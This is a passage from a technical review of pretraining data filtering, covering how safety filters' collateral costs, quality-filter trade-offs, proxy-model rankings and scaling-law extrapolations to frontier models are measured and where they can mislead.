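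The average rise in loss is only 0.002 nats, but it could be concentrated in a small share of non-viral proteins. The wider filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, or 3.9% of the non-viral total. If the whole rise fell on proteins like these, their loss rose by about 0.05 nats, a third of the rise on viral proteins in the same test. The researchers did not report the loss on these proteins separately.

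Roland and colleagues measured performance on general text, the retained domain, as a compute ratio. The filtered models averaged 0.99 at 800 million parameters, and the ratio stayed close to 1 from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the text they removed was less than 1% of the total and was already sorted by subject, so their filter never removed general web pages by mistake, whereas a real classifier would. The result shows that removing a small, cleanly separated subject does little harm to performance on general text, but it is weak evidence about the harm from a filter's errors.

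Rathi and Radford did use an imperfect classifier, and among MMLU's retained subjects, their largest models did worse only in biology, and only slightly. They also trained models of up to 521 million parameters with stricter and looser filters, and found that stricter filters raised the loss on retained text in every case. They expect strict filters to harm sufficiently large models less, because those models would learn the retained subjects from the remaining text.

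### How small a cost the ladders could have detected

The table estimates the smallest real cost that each comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting. The estimates for the loss-based results assume seed noise of 0.005 nats, somewhat below the 0.008 measured in 300-million-parameter language models. They convert nats to compute with the loss formula from Muennighoff et al. (2023).

| Comparison | Reported result | Detectable cost |
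|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues, non-viral loss at one size | Change of at most 0.008 nats | About 0.02 nats |
| Roland and colleagues, general text at 800 million parameters | Compute ratio of 0.99 | About 7% of compute |
| Roland and colleagues, general text at 5 billion parameters | Close to the unfiltered model | About 25% of compute |
| Rathi and Radford, MMLU biology at 1.8 billion parameters | Slight drop | About 9 points |

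The biology test is the weakest evidence here because it has only about 450 questions. Noise could easily explain the slight drop or hide a larger one. The rise in retained loss under stricter filters is better evidence of real collateral harm because it is a trend across many models.

A 0.02-nat increase in loss on non-viral proteins is substantial when converted into the extra training needed to offset it. The released ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters had 3.3 times as much training as Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered model, and its loss on non-viral proteins was only 0.042 nats lower. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.02 nats takes roughly three quarters more training, and even 0.008 nats takes about a quarter more. The conversion is rough because the two models differ in their data and learning-rate schedules.

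The same rise in loss also wastes a larger share of compute as models grow, because larger models need more compute to lower the loss by the same amount. By the 2023 formula, a rise of 0.005 nats wastes about 4% of the compute of a compute-optimal model with 800 million parameters, 7% at 5 billion and 31% at 500 billion. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the models the formula is based on, but the upward trend is clear. Even if the collateral cost stayed constant in nats, it would not stay small as a share of a frontier run's compute.

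### How unfiltered text overtakes quality filters

Mohri and Duchi asked which version of a dataset gives the best model if compute is no object. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of this pool. Three used a single rule each:

- A rule that requires common English words kept 50.4% of the tokens.
- A rule against repetitive text kept 45.3%.
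- An English-language classifier kept 28.2%.

The fourth version, which imitates the RefinedWeb dataset, combined these rules with others and kept 13%. The fifth, DCLM-Baseline, added a quality classifier and deduplication, and kept 2.1%.

The experiments used models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on each version of the data for up to 100 billion tokens, with the length of training and the weight decay tuned. Loss was averaged over three cleaner collections: filtered web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks. This choice of test data makes the result more surprising, because models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually predicted clean text best.

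The filtered model has lower loss early in training because more of its data is useful. But the RefinedWeb version of the pool has only about 87 million tokens, so a run of 1 billion tokens goes through it more than 11 times. The model learns less from each pass, and eventually its loss stops falling or starts to rise. The model trained on the full pool gets more junk, but it also continues to get useful text that the filter removed. If it is large enough to learn from both, its loss falls below the filtered model's, and the two curves of loss against training tokens cross.

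Whether the unfiltered pool eventually overtakes the filtered data depends on model size. At 15 million parameters, the pool looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters. At 330 million and above, it beat all five, and it did so earlier in larger models.

The crossing also depends on the size of the pool. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on the pool overtook those trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. A model trained for as long on the filtered data would have gone through its smaller dataset about 8, 23 and 77 times, respectively. Models of 80 million parameters had a crossing with the smallest pool but none with the largest.

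To extend the result to all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, Mohri and Duchi repeated the comparison with models of up to 7 billion parameters and fitted curves to the crossing points. They extrapolated once with training length fixed at 600 tokens per parameter and once with it fixed at four passes over the pool. In both cases, they predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOPs. They estimate that frontier pretraining uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs for 2030.

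The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because they describe very different models. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, and the second about 170 trillion parameters and four passes. Both extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested. The evidence that a crossing exists in small pools is much stronger than the evidence for where it occurs in the full pool.

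Deliberately adding random strings of letters to the training data hurt small models, but the damage shrank as models grew. Adding web pages with their words in shuffled order helped. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture beat the original pool except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. A model can still learn from a shuffled page about France that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together.

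Mohri and Duchi explain the role of size with a simplified linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks. If the model has too little capacity for all of them, junk tasks compete with useful ones. With enough capacity, it can learn each task separately, and the junk tasks do no harm.

### Larger models prefer looser filters even with plenty of text

A filter can become less useful even when text isn't scarce. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a similar trend without repeating any data. The study ranked web documents by their similarity to the training questions of standard benchmarks, kept the top few percent by tokens, and trained models on the documents it kept. It trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs and used scaling laws to compare the filters.

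The best share of the data to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to the top 30% at 10²³. The training runs did not extend to 10²³ FLOPs, so the 30% figure must come from the fitted curves. According to the study, the share rose because larger models benefit more from variety.

If the trend through these two points continued, keeping all the data would become the best choice at around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, far below the 10³⁰ in the other study. The two figures don't conflict, because "all the data" means something different in each study. The 2025 study started from 24 trillion tokens that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, about a tenth of the raw collection. The extrapolation is also weak because it relies on only two points.

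The measured effect of filtering also depends on the test. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on text that a classifier judged similar to a high-quality collection. Stricter filters generally raised scores on ARC-Easy. But for several of the collections they tried, the strictest filters made models worse at predicting the high-quality text itself, sometimes worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

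The researchers split one collection into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filters lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part but raised it sharply on the lowest-scoring part. A safety team that looked only at benchmark averages could miss this damage.

### What carries over to safety filters

These studies leave little doubt that large models can learn something from nearly any text. The harmless documents that a safety filter removes by mistake are presumably useful too, and a larger model may be able to learn more from them. But quality filters and safety filters use different criteria to decide what to remove.

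A quality filter is supposed to improve the model, and the filtered and unfiltered curves cross when that advantage runs out. A safety filter's effect on the retained domain starts near zero, so the question is how far the filtered model can fall below the unfiltered one.

The less text a filter removes, the less a model can lose from running short of data. DCLM-Baseline keeps only a forty-eighth of the text, so a long run soon exhausts it. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter keeps about 92%. If the filtered model repeats its text to make up the difference, the loss of effective data under the 2023 repetition law is 0.03% when the unfiltered model makes one pass, 1% at four passes and 2.6% at ten. However long training lasts, the loss under this law never exceeds 8.4%, the share of text removed. For general text, then, a data shortage can't make a safety filter the kind of handicap that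 the quality filters became.

The preference for looser filters supports the same conclusion. Even at 10²³ FLOPs, the best dataset in the 2025 study left out 70% of an already cleaned pool. By comparison, a safety filter that removes a few percent of documents regardless of their quality is a small change.

A second model in Mohri and Duchi's paper helps to show where damage could still occur. It treats a language model's answer to a question as a vote among similar training examples. Suppose a share $p$ of those examples give the right answer, and let $r$ be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong examples, divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. The filter then lowers the loss on that question by

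$$-\ln\big(p + (1-p)\,r\big).$$

A good quality filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones, so $r$ is below 1 and the loss falls. A safety filter selects by subject. If it removes right and wrong statements about harmless microbiology at the same rate, $r$ is 1 and the loss stays the same, as long as some relevant examples remain. If the filter removes every document that answers a question, the model has no examples from which to learn the answer.

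A filter can remove only 1% of a corpus and still remove most of its text about one harmless subject, so an average over the whole corpus is the wrong measure of collateral damage.

### When false positives begin to matter

A simple calculation shows how a filter's mistakes could become more costly with size. Suppose the number of harmless facts in a field that appear in at least $n$ documents falls in proportion to $n^{-a}$, so that a few facts are common and many are rare. A model learns a fact once it has seen it $k$ times, and larger models need fewer repetitions. If the filter wrongly removes a share $h$ of the field's harmless documents, evenly across facts, the filtered model learns

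$$(1-h)^a$$

as many of the field's facts as the unfiltered one. The number $k$ has dropped out, so models of all sizes lose the same share of what they would have known. But larger models would have known more, so they lose more facts.

With $a = 1$ and $h = 10\%$, a small model that scores 10 points above chance on the field would lose 1 point, which few experiments could detect. A large model that scores 60 points above chance would lose 6. Small models that score close to chance have few points to lose, so experiments on them can miss a collateral cost, just as they can miss a target effect.

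The calculation also gives a rough limit on $h$, which has to stay below about 1.7% to keep the larger model's loss below 1 point. If the field's harmless documents make up 5% of the corpus (an invented figure), the filter can wrongly remove enough of them to equal up to 0.08% of all documents.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter probably exceeds this budget. In tests on labelled documents, more than half of those it removed were harmless. If the same was true in the corpus, the harmless documents it removed made up over 4% of the corpus. Even if only a quarter of them came from the field being scored, $h$ would be about 21%. By this reasoning, the filter would lower a model's score in that field by about 2 points if the model was 10 points above chance, and 13 points if it was 60 points above chance.

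These figures probably overestimate the loss for textbook material. A fact that appears in 1,000 documents still appears in about 790 after such a filter, and a large model would learn it anyway. On a fixed test of well-known facts, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores might widen with scale as models first become able to learn those facts, then narrow as the filtered model catches up. Rathi and Radford expect large models to tolerate strict filters, which is most plausible for this kind of knowledge.

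Filtering is more likely to erase specialised knowledge, which may appear in only a handful of documents. A filter's mistakes are also correlated. A keyword list that flags one paper on a harmless microbe will probably flag the others too, since they use the same terms. If a filter instead removed each document independently with a probability of 21%, a fact that appears in two documents would lose both only about 4% of the time. When every source of a fact is gone, a larger model can recover it only by inferring it from related text or reading it in the prompt.

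In the protein models, removing one group of viral families did little harm to the others, which is some reassurance about neighbouring subjects. But that filter also avoided a classifier's mistakes, because it sorted proteins by their recorded species. A better test would apply an error-prone filter at several model sizes and measure loss on harmless documents that the filter would have flagged, all held out from training. This would show whether filtering does more harm on those documents as models grow, even if its average effect over all text stays flat.

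### Whether small models rank datasets correctly

Developers often choose between datasets by training small proxy models on each and picking the dataset whose models perform best. If the datasets rank the same way at larger model sizes, developers can compare them without paying for large runs.

*DataDecide* (2025) measured how accurately smaller models predicted which text collection would do better at 1 billion parameters. It compared 25 collections using models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Predicting the winner on MMLU or ARC took much less compute than on HellaSwag, and SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at any scale. Small models may therefore predict a larger model's result on one retained capability but not on another.

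The best learning rate may also differ between datasets, so comparing them at a single rate can skew the ranking towards those it suits. Tuning the rate for each dataset would avoid this but would take many more runs.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proposes training the proxies at a very low learning rate instead. The reasoning starts from a single training step. If a batch from some dataset has gradient $g$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the loss on held-out text after the step is approximately

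$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top H g,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $H$ describes how the loss curves around them. The middle term measures how well the dataset's updates agree with what the held-out text requires. The last term depends on the curvature and can change the order of two datasets. Because it shrinks with the square of $\eta$, a low enough rate makes it negligible.

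In the paper's experiments, dataset rankings agreed almost perfectly across model sizes when small and large models were both trained with tiny learning rates. The rankings from these small models were also similar to those from fully tuned large models.

Nait Saada and colleagues used small proxy models to estimate whether training on cleaner text helps a model even on messy text, and found the estimates reliable.

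The quality-filter studies show when such rankings can fail. In Mohri and Duchi's experiments, researchers relying on a 15-million-parameter proxy would have rejected the unfiltered pool, which was best for much larger models after enough training. Relying on a proxy trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would likewise lead them to choose a much stricter filter than a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs needs. A ranking is more likely to hold if the small and large runs repeat their data about equally often and the datasets don't differ greatly in variety.

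### Why the size of a cost is harder to predict

A ranking is correct as long as the predicted difference has the right sign. Suppose two text collections would differ by 0.05 nats in a large model, and a small-scale prediction of that difference has a standard error of 0.02. The prediction ranks them correctly 99.4% of the time. But the predicted difference could easily fall anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09 nats, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether a collateral cost is acceptable.

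For example, the benchmark-similarity filter in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* beat strong existing filters at every scale tested, but its advantage was equivalent to anywhere from 1.8 to 2.8 times the compute, depending on the comparison.

Filtered and unfiltered arms are also much harder to rank than the collections in these studies because they share most of their text. A proxy method that ranks 25 distinct collections very well can still be nearly useless for this comparison. For example, if the true difference in loss is 0.003 nats and seed noise gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of 0.007 nats, one run per arm ranks them correctly only about 67% of the time.

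The tiny learning rate doesn't solve this problem either. It makes the ranking of datasets more stable by keeping the model close to where it started, so the model learns much less than it would in a normal run. A collateral cost that comes from missing facts may not appear until the unfiltered model has trained long enough to learn those facts.

For a safety filter, the size of the loss is often more useful to know than which model scores higher. A developer may already expect the filtered model to be slightly worse on harmless biology and accept that, but the decision to filter depends on whether the model will lose half a point or six points.

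## Fitting and testing an extrapolation

A size ladder shows how a filter's effects change across models that researchers can afford to train. To predict those effects in a frontier model, experimenters fit a curve to the ladder's results and extend it, usually by a factor of thousands or millions in compute. Several curves may fit the results equally well but give very different predictions at frontier scale.

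### Building the ladder

The experimenter uses the same filter and the same rule for replacing removed text at every model size. If the larger models' data were filtered with a better classifier, the curve would mix the effect of size with the effect of better filtering. The share of target text in the unfiltered data should stay constant for the same reason.

The next step is to train matched pairs at five or more sizes. A power law that levels off has three unknown constants, so holding out one of five sizes leaves four points for the fit, only one more than the minimum. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which studied scaling in models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, recommends a few well-separated sizes over many close together. The small sizes take little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much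 compute as 64 runs at 134 million or about 1,000 at 34 million.

The experimenter also has to choose how training tokens change with model size. On a compute-optimal line, with 20 tokens per parameter, compute is

$$C = 6P \times 20P = 120P^2.$$

On a fixed-token line, every model trains on the same number of tokens. This isolates the effect of model size but leads to impossibly large models. At 300 billion tokens, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly frontier scale, would need 280 trillion parameters. For the same compute, the compute-optimal line gives a more plausible 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens.

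Developers often train smaller models for longer than that. Mohri and Duchi took their ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model. With that ratio, the same compute would train about 370 billion parameters. An experimenter with a particular model in mind can fit a surface to each arm instead of a line:

$$L(P, D) = E + \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

This requires a few extra pairs with unusually long or short training, so that the fit can separate the effect of parameters from the effect of tokens.

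### Fitting each arm separately

Along a single line, the experimenter fits one curve to the unfiltered models' loss on target text and another to the filtered models' loss:

$$L_U(C) = E_U + A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_F(C) = E_F + B\,C^{-\beta}.$$

The constants $E_U$ and $E_F$ are the losses that would remain with unlimited compute. Fitting the arms separately shows whether a gap is widening because the filtered models have stopped improving or because the unfiltered ones are improving faster.

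As compute grows, the other terms shrink towards zero and the gap approaches $E_F - E_U$. If the experimenter gives both arms the same floor, the fit will predict that the gap eventually closes, whatever the data. This assumes that a large enough filtered model could work out everything it would have learned from the removed text. Separate floors allow part of the gap to be permanent.

Leaving the floors out is an assumption too. Roland and colleagues fit their reference curve without one, so that they can convert any loss into an amount of compute. This works well within the range of their measurements. If an experimenter extends two such curves, though, both losses fall towards zero. The gap in nats is largest when

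$$\frac{L_F}{L_U} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

and shrinks after that, while the slowdown keeps growing. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.04, the gap peaks when the filtered loss is 25% above the unfiltered one. Someone could use the same pair of curves to argue that filtering gets ever stronger or that it wears off, depending on the unit.

Small models give little information about a curve's floor, the value at which it levels off. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to several independent samples, each of 128 runs at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Assumptions about the floor can therefore reverse a conclusion. When the researchers compared two language model designs, the first appeared to win eventually if each design had its own floor, but the second stayed ahead if they shared a floor. The researchers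 gave more weight to the comparison near the data, where the second design also did better. In a filtering ablation, the experimenter should fit the curves with separate floors and with a shared floor, and report both results.

The fit should use only finished runs. Lourie and colleagues cut their squared prediction error by 98% when they lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. Roland and colleagues, however, took their reference curve from checkpoints of a run that kept its learning rate constant until the last tenth of training. A checkpoint from the middle of that run probably has a higher loss than a finished model trained with the same compute. The filtered models had finished training, so this comparison makes them look better than it should and probably understates the slowdown.

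### A worked example

Before training the largest pair, the experimenter writes down each candidate formula and its prediction for that pair. This prevents them from choosing a formula because it happens to fit the result.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team trains eight compute-optimal pairs of models at each of four sizes and one pair at a fifth, larger size. Seed noise gives each model's loss a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, so the mean loss gap within pairs has a standard error of 0.0025 nats at each of the four smaller sizes and 0.007 nats at the largest. The team fits the gap directly to keep the arithmetic short.

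Let $x$ be the number of orders of magnitude by which training compute exceeds 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The team tries three curves:

$$g_{\text{rising}} = 0.0375\,(1 + x)$$

$$g_{\text{levelling}} = \frac{0.24}{1 + e^{-(x-2.2)/1.4}}$$

$$g_{\text{falling}} = 0.173\,e^{-0.0793\,(x-4.32)^2}$$

The first gap keeps growing with the logarithm of compute, and the second levels off at 0.24 nats. The third peaks and then shrinks, which could happen if very large models were able to learn the target domain from the little text that the filter missed. The team fits all three to only the four smallest sizes.

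| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Measured gap (nats) | Rising | Levelling | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 29 million | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 million | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 10¹⁹ | 290 million | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| 10²⁰ | 910 million | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| 10²¹ (held out) | 2.9 billion | 0.184 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| 10²² | 9.1 billion | | 0.225 | 0.211 | 0.167 |
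| 10²³ | 29 billion | | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.138 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | | 0.338 | 0.236 | 0.059 |

Each curve explains 99.8% of the variation at the small sizes. The rising and levelling curves make the same prediction for the held-out pair, within 0.004 nats of the measurement. The falling curve misses by 0.012 nats, but noise at the small sizes makes its prediction uncertain by about 0.013, so the team can't rule it out either.

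Four orders of magnitude beyond the held-out pair, the predictions differ almost sixfold. The rising curve predicts that the filtered model will give the target text 29% less probability per token than the unfiltered one, while the falling curve predicts 6% less.

A standard 95% interval around the rising curve runs from 0.32 to 0.35 nats at 10²⁵ FLOPs. This interval accounts only for measurement noise and excludes what the other two curves predict. A more realistic forecast is 0.06 to 0.34 nats, though this range covers only the curve shapes that the team considered.

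The ladder is much more useful for short extrapolations. At 10²² FLOPs, ten times the compute of the held-out model, all three curves predict a gap between 0.17 and 0.23 nats. A paper could reasonably report a forecast for that scale and say that the data don't show what happens at much larger scales. To tell the curves apart, the team would need to train a pair of models at around 10²³ FLOPs each, which together would take nearly nine times the compute of one of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

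Errors also affect the forecast more at some model sizes than at others. If the measured gap at 910 million parameters were 0.005 nats too high, the rising curve's forecast at 10²⁵ FLOPs would go up by 0.011 nats. The same error at 29 million parameters would lower the forecast by 0.009 nats, and at 91 million by only 0.002. Lourie and colleagues likewise note, in discussing how to plan a ladder, that sizes near the middle have less influence on the forecast and can tolerate larger errors.

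### The distance to frontier models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. xAI published Grok 4's model card in August 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs in December 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs.

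Both figures are rough. Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses too little to estimate it directly.

The table uses $6PD$ for the filtering studies.

| Largest model in | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Factor to 5 × 10²⁶ | Factor to 4 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million | 10 million |
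| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 170,000 | 1.3 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 22,000 | 180,000 |

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to frontier scale, but they trained models of only one size, so their results don't give a slope to extrapolate. The other two studies do. Roland and colleagues' models span four orders of magnitude in compute, and extrapolating to Grok 4's scale would cover another 5.2. Rathi and Radford's models span 2.9 orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation would cover another 6.1.

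By comparison, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of up to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of one with 268 million, which used about 60 times the compute. Predicting the loss of ordinary models is easier than predicting a small difference between two arms.

Uncertainty about frontier compute matters less than uncertainty about the shape of the curve. In the worked example, an eightfold increase in compute adds only 0.03 nats to the rising curve, whereas the rising and levelling curves already differ by 0.10 nats at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

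### From loss to test scores

A developer cares about what a model can do, so the experimenter still has to turn a predicted loss into a predicted score. On a multiple-choice test, a model can improve its loss for a long time while its score stays at chance. The score may then rise quickly and level off near the top. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites earlier work that fitted S-shaped curves to scores on MMLU and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Written in terms of loss, such a curve is

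$$S(L) = c + \frac{a - c}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}},$$

where $c$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the highest score the models can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at which they are halfway between the two, and $k$ sets how steep the rise is.

To continue the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 95%, $k$ is 8 and $L_0$ is 2.4 nats. Suppose also that the unfiltered model's loss on target text is 3.0 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 2.2 nats at 10²⁵.

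At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the unfiltered model scores 25.6% and the filtered one 25.2%. On a test as long as WMDP-Bio, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the experimenter would see no target effect, even though the gap in loss is clear. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the unfiltered model scores 83%. The filtered model scores 42% if the gap in loss has kept rising, 55% if it has levelled off and 78% if it has fallen. The target effect could therefore be from 5 to 41 points, and the experimenter could not narrow that range using the small models' scores.

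This calculation uses one S-shaped curve for both arms, which may be wrong. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A filter changes the data, so a filtered model and a smaller unfiltered one with the same loss on target text may score quite differently on a test.

Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments have limited power to predict how a change in data will affect large models. This problem is serious for predicting test scores but less so for predicting target loss, because a filtering ablation can measure target loss directly in both arms at every model size.

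The experimenter can check whether one curve is enough for both arms by plotting score against loss, using model sizes and tests where scores are above chance. If the points from both arms fall along the same curve, the same conversion from loss to score probably works for both in that range. Otherwise, each arm needs its own curve. If the filtered model scores at chance at every size the experimenter can train, the experimenter can't fit a curve for that arm.

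Recent studies suggest that scores are hard to predict even without filtering. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that a simple scaling law closely fitted task performance in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. It attributes part of the difficulty of predicting scores to averaging the loss over all tokens, which hides changes in particular ones. The paper's neural network, which predicts scores from the losses on individual tokens, did 44% better than S-shaped curves across 66 tasks.

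That approach might suit filtering, because removing a subject raises the loss mostly on a few specialised terms. Experimenters should therefore save token-level losses at every size, even if they only plan to report the average. They can also record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which may start to rise while accuracy is still at chance. According to Lourie and colleagues, choosing the measure carefully makes some tasks more predictable, but not all.

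### Signs of a bad extrapolation

An extrapolation is suspect if the ladder's training settings, such as the learning rate, were tuned at only one model size. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Lourie and colleagues sampled settings at random and found that 7.9% came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They couldn't recover a scaling law with only 4 or 16 settings per size. They could see one with 64, and it was accurate with 256. The experimenter can't assume that poor tuning affects both arms of a filtering ablation equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

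Both language ladders handled tuning fairly well. Rathi and Radford tuned narrow models, using a method designed to keep the best settings the same as models get wider. Roland and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size at four sizes, from 50 million to 400 million parameters, and extrapolated to larger models. At 5 billion parameters, their formula gave a batch of about 2,750 sequences, while a similar formula from another group would have given about 2,000. The settings were therefore checked least thoroughly for the largest models, which strongly influence any forecast.

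Using a single seed at the largest sizes is risky for the same reason. Roland and colleagues did only one run at each of their two largest sizes, so we can't tell how much of the change between those sizes is due to chance. At the smaller sizes, their confidence intervals include variation between the filtered runs but not uncertainty in the unfiltered reference.

The training recipe can also change between model sizes. Training software often sums the gradients from several small batches before each update. Below 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues mixed different kinds of text within each update for their unfiltered models but not for their filtered ones. At 5 billion, they did so for both. In a test at 200 million parameters, training an unfiltered model without mixing lowered its compute ratio to 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on specialised text. For two alternatives to filtering,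 training without mixing changed the ratio on removed subjects by at most 0.01, so the main trend probably holds. The researchers didn't report the same check for filtering itself.

A trend can look reassuringly flat because the scores are at their floor. With the answer options hidden, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored about 24% on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. If models half and a quarter of its size also scored 24%, the three points would form a flat line, but we couldn't use it to predict when a larger filtered model might start to do better than chance.

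Another warning sign is reading a reference curve outside the range of its data, which seems to have happened with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown. According to their appendix, they joined the unfiltered models' results with straight lines on logarithmic axes. The 7,000-fold figure relies on a point below their smallest model, so they would have had to extend the lowest line to reach it.

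The appendix lists settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which would have used about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and including it would put the reading inside the range. However, the paper says the series starts at 61 million parameters and mentions a 13-million-parameter model only as a weak classifier. If Rathi and Radford did extend the line, and the true slope below 61 million parameters is 30% steeper or shallower than they assumed, the slowdown would be anywhere from about 4,400 to 17,000 times. The effect would still be very large, but the single figure implies more precision than the extrapolation supports.

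The points used to fit an extrapolation are sometimes themselves predictions. Mohri and Duchi forecast that unfiltered text will overtake text selected by a standard quality filter near 10³⁰ FLOPs, based on straight-line fits that explain over 99% of the variation. But for some combinations of model size and dataset, they stopped training before the unfiltered text had overtaken the filtered text and estimated the crossing by extending the loss curve. They then fitted a second curve to interpolate between the crossings and a third to estimate the crossing for the full dataset. The 99% figure measures only how well the last curve fits the output of the earlier ones, so it leaves out any error in the earlier fits.

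## What differs in a frontier model besides size

A curve fitted to a size ladder predicts the result of repeating the same experiment with a larger model. Frontier developers also train on far more text, continue with long stages of post-training, and then give the model tools such as web search. The resulting models are much better at reasoning, too. Any of these differences could weaken a filter's effect, and most public ablations don't cover them.

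### More text gets past the filter

Every filter misses some documents. Suppose a corpus has $D$ tokens, a share $q$ of them belongs to the target domain, and the filter catches a share $\rho$ of that target text (its recall). The filtered model then still trains on

$$M = (1-\rho)\,q\,D$$

tokens of target text. If recall stays the same, $M$ grows in proportion to the corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a recall of about 98% on labelled documents. We don't know how many target documents their corpus held, but we can estimate the number roughly from their classifier, which scored 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million, above 0.5. If those were the target documents that the list caught, the 2% it missed would be about 79,000 documents, or 96 million tokens at average length.

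A compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs would use about 41 trillion tokens, 82 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run. If the filter's recall and the share of target text stayed the same, about 6.5 million target documents would get through, compared with 3.9 million in the small unfiltered model's training data. The filtered frontier model would therefore train on 1.6 times as much target text as the small model with no filter. This ratio is the fraction of target documents the filter misses (0.02) times the increase in tokens (82), so it doesn't depend on the guess about how many target documents there were.

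The table gives the same ratio for other cases. A value of 1 means the filtered model trains on as much target text as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did in pretraining.

| Recall | 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens | 41 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 8.2 |

The calculation may be too pessimistic about the corpus. The supply of scientific papers is limited, so the share of target text could fall as a developer adds more web pages, and many of the missed documents would repeat the same facts. The calculation also probably overestimates recall. O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% recall on documents that were largely scientific, and their corpus was in English. Suppose a tenth of a frontier corpus's target text is in other languages, and an English keyword list catches half of it. Overall recall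 would drop to 93%, and 3.4 times as much target text would get through.

Short passages can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 could produce some basic French, even though OpenAI trained it on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French. A filter that judges each document by its main subject would miss such passages.

The size ladders offer some reassurance about the text a classifier misses. Rathi and Radford's largest model trained on 30 times as much text as their smallest, so their classifier must have missed roughly 30 times as much medical text, yet the target effect still grew. However, the largest unfiltered model also trained on 30 times as much medical text as the smallest one. Because the target effect compares two models of the same size, it can grow even while the filtered model learns more about the target. A developer who wants to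 keep a model below some level of danger therefore needs to know the filtered model's own score as well as the target effect.

Researchers could test this by deliberately leaving a known amount of target text in the training data. They would need a harmless target that they can label almost perfectly, such as the viral proteins in Maiwald and colleagues' study, each of which has a recorded species. As the corpus grows, the amount left in would stay at 2% of the target text in one series of models and at a fixed number of sequences in another. If the filtered models in the first series do much better on the target than those in the second, frontier developers will need far higher recall than small experiments suggest.

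### What labelling errors cost

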